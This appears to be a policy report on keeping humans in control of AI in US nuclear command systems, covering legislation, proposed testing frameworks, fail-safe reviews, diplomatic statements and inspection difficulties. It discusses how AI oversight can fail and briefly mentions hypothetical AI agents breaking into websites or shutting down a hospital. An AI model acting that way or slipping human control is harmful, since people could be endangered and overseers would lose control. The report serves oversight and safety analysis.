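The broadest American measure is a fail-safe review, which Congress ordered in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The act required the Secretary of Defense to arrange an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the missile warning system. The reviewers had to consider how accidents, misinterpretation, cyberattacks and unexpected technology could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of a weapon.

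This scope is wide enough to include shared dependencies, because the reviewers could examine the whole system instead of one component at a time. But the Pentagon has published almost nothing about the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers looked for common software and suppliers, or whether anyone acted on their advice. A list of weaknesses has to stay secret, but the Pentagon could publish the number of recommendations it accepted. The law passed 11 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Congress was probably not thinking of generative AI.

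Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025 states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. The section also mentions the functioning of weapon systems and the validation of messages from commanders. It is a statement of policy, however, and sets no tests or deadlines. Crews would still satisfy the principle if they carried out by hand an order based on a false warning.

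The act for fiscal 2026 mainly added general rules. It required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, and a steering committee to study more advanced AI. A common assessment might show that several offices rely on the same model, but neither provision is specific to missile warning.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 bill would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought this ban since 2023. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president deciding whether to launch could therefore still choose among options that AI had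 helped to prepare.

The committee would also require military AI systems to allow manual control, give their operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work under realistic conditions, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The provision most relevant to shared faults is a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An analyst could use it to notice that two unrelated offices had reported the same error, and trace the error to a component they shared. NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers before June 1980, so nobody could have done this for its early faults. The House bill contains a similar programme, which would also track vulnerabilities found during development and purchasing, according to MeriTalk's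 *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

Other parts of the same bills could create new shared dependencies. The Senate version calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents (MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). The House version would speed up approval of AI models on department-wide platforms (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). Neither summary mentions NC3, so any effect on nuclear decisions would probably be indirect.

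None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had already failed to open debate on its own version. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain and politically complicated. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, has to start again. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's AI provisions are largely based, is in line to chair the committee. Similar language could well return as a result.

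Older safety rules apply to some software. The armed services certify equipment before they use it with nuclear weapons. For its most critical software, the Air Force also requires a *nuclear safety cross-check analysis*, in which an organisation independent of the developer searches for faults or malicious code that could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. These rules mainly concern software that can affect a weapon, for example by arming or targeting it. A model that summarises intelligence would probably fall outside them, even if its summary helped convince a president that an attack was coming. The analysis also works best when engineers can trace what each part of a program does, which is very difficult with a large learned model.

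### A framework for assessing AI

The Federation of American Scientists published a more detailed proposal, by a fellow in one of its policy programmes, for assessing AI before the government uses it in nuclear systems. It would cover both NC3 and the maintenance of warheads, with stricter oversight wherever a failure could directly contribute to escalation. The work would go as follows:

1. STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write the framework together.
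2. Testers would measure how often a model states false information with confidence. They would use realistic conditions and, where necessary, secret military data, because results from public tests might not carry over.
3. They would watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see how much the operators relied on it.
4. A team would simulate attacks on the system, such as corrupted training data or deceptive inputs, and study how both the software and its operators responded.
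5. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply the framework with STRATCOM, and DARPA and the nuclear agency would advise on technical questions.
6. DARPA and the AI office would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body that approves requirements for nuclear weapons, or one of its subcommittees.

The third step is particularly useful because most experiments on automation bias use people who are rested and have little at stake. Joining a subcommittee would be fairly easy, since the Council can create or change subcommittees without a new law.

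However, all three kinds of test would examine one AI system at a time and could miss a fault that two systems share. Suppose two warning models each give a false alarm on 10 of 10,000 harmless test events. Their scores are the same whether they fail on the same ten events or on different ones. But if commanders require both models to agree, failing on the same events produces ten false confirmations, while failing on different events produces none. The framework would need an extra test that gives both models the same inputs and counts the failures they share, as well as a map of what each system depends on.

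Lack of independence is another weakness. STRATCOM would help write the rules and then apply them to tools that it wants to use, and the AI office exists partly to speed up AI adoption. Both organizations' knowledge is essential, but someone with no stake in the outcome should also see the test results.

### Fail-safe reviews that include AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct periodic, independent fail-safe reviews that include AI. These reviews would cover more than the Federation's framework does, adding intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information that leaders receive.

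The reviewers would first find out where AI is in use and how it could fail. In the United States, they would need inventories from the intelligence agencies and conventional forces as well as STRATCOM. The Initiative points out that most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of specialist.

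Reviewers would have to re-examine three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews. The first is that systems behave largely as their designers intended. For a learned model, reviewers could ask the operators to show how it responds to missing data or unfamiliar events. The second is that human judgement remains central, which reviewers could check by finding out what information officers have that the AI hasn't already processed. The third is that engineers can test the technology adequately. If they can't, the agency in charge would have to limit what the system does or justify using it anyway.

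This approach is better suited to finding shared dependencies, because reviewers could follow one model or supplier through several organisations. Its main weakness is that such reviews are rare. The previous American one, under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, began in December 1990, 31 years before Congress ordered the next. AI companies update their models several times a year, so reviewers would need to specify which changes, such as a new supplier or a retrained model, require a fresh check before the next full review.

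A fail-safe review has a great advantage over an international agreement because a government can do it alone, using people with security clearances, and benefits from fixing its own faults whatever its rivals do.

### Promises of human control

The United States made its first official promise about AI and nuclear decisions in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Chris McGuire, a former official, told ChinaTalk that when he suggested the idea in 2021, Pentagon staff wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He thinks the promise got into the review partly because the staff had more pressing concerns. It was easy to make, since nobody involved seems to have been planning to do what it ruled out.

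France, the United Kingdom and the United States similarly promised in a joint 2022 paper to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and intelligence. But the three governments did not promise that the human would have independent evidence, and an officer who reads out a fused assessment is involved in informing the President even if that officer has no other way to check it.

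The United States later drafted similar language for an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI. According to Shanahan, the published version does not mention nuclear weapons or their command systems.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that this statement was simpler and less expansive than the American statement. He would not call it an agreement, but he considered it an achievement to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting. China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. The statement is not legally binding, and it does not cover warning systems, suppliers or intelligence.

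### The United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in December 2025. It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it.

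This demand is broader than the Biden-Xi statement because it applies to entire command systems. It could cover a fusion model or an automatic message router. But the clause does not define control or oversight, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks in Geneva on military AI in general. The United States and Russia were among the five opponents. A year earlier, only Russia and North Korea had opposed a text on the same subject when an Assembly committee approved it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States therefore changed its position in 2025, which makes its support for a binding treaty less likely in the near future.

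The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, but it does not cover AI or the design of command systems. Its members meet every few years to review how well they are carrying it out. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reports that the 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, so it produced no agreed commitment on AI. Even a successful conference would probably have produced only a political commitment.

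### The American and Chinese dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements are nearly the same, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese government to AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the American announcement did not give a start date for the channel, define an incident or specify what information each side would share.

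Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with civilian incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into websites or shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

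Such a channel could limit the harm from a single point of failure, though it would not remove it. If a bad software update caused a false alarm and American bombers started their engines, an early explanation might stop China from raising its own alert. The explanation would have to come quickly, but technical staff who normally handle reports about companies could easily take longer to explain a fault than a missile takes to arrive.

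The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the US-China AI dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 19 November, Xi told President Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither remark is specifically about nuclear command.

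At the same meeting, the leaders agreed to prepare an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Nuclear specialists use that phrase to mean that neither side has a strong reason to strike first, but Xi applied it to the whole relationship, including trade. McGuire told VOA's readers to expect little more, saying the September results may already be close to the most that relations currently allow.

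### Arguments over binding rules

Mexico, which led the UN resolution on nuclear command, worried that AI could introduce programming mistakes, cyber failures and autonomous behaviour into the management of nuclear weapons, according to OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026). States without nuclear weapons have a strong case for a say, because they would suffer from a nuclear war they had no power to prevent. Shanahan says that, without agreements or accepted norms, a state is more likely to put AI directly into its command system. Even a rival's mistaken belief that it had done so could be destabilising.

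The United States objects to international control of AI more generally. At the Security Council in September 2026, its representative opposed global governance of AI and transferring responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report. China's representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to preserve a monopoly. Russia is willing to support UN texts on civilian AI. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI and development, which explicitly excludes military uses.

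The American, British and French votes against the nuclear resolution are harder to interpret, because all three governments had already promised human control. They may have voted no partly because the resolution calls for human control over whole command systems, while their promise applies to actions critical to a decision. A government might fear that critics would use the broader wording against automatic warning software that has worked for decades.

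McGuire opposes a complete ban on AI in NC3 because it would also prohibit uses that might make false warnings less likely. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may also want to keep some automation as insurance, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. These are reasons for narrow rules rather than no rules. For example, a rule against using a fusion model as the only source of a warning would still let states use AI to filter out false tracks.

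### Why compliance is hard to verify

Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large, take years to build, and are often visible from satellites. Software can run on an ordinary computer inside a closed building, and staff could remove it before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. The established methods also have less support now, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026.

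Inspectors would first need a definition of AI. Missile warning has long used rule-based software, and a product that combines fixed rules with a small learned component might or might not count as AI. Inspectors would then need access to code and data connections, which are among a nuclear state's most sensitive secrets, and an enemy could use the same access to learn how to disable the system.

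Inspecting a random sample of components would not solve the problem. Suppose a command system has 200 components, one of which contains a banned model, and inspectors may examine 20 chosen at random. They would have only a 10 per cent chance of examining that component, and might not recognise the model if they did. Inspectors would usually find nothing whether or not the system contained a banned model, so a clean inspection would be weak evidence of compliance.

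A foreign inspector would find it even harder to rule out shared components. The Pentagon's own contractors had to search their products for Claude, and an inspector would know much less than they did. The inspector would also have to trace connections to intelligence systems outside NC3. And the inspector could not tell from the equipment whether an officer questions a warning or approves whatever appears on the screen.

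The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Some safeguards would be easier to demonstrate than the absence of AI. For example, a state could invite observers to an exercise in which staff switch off the fusion computer and assess simulated data read to them over a telephone line from a radar site. The state would not have to reveal its code or the radar's real performance. The host could script the exercise, and observers could not be sure that staff would use the line in a real crisis, but they would have seen that a separate route existed and that staff knew how to use it.
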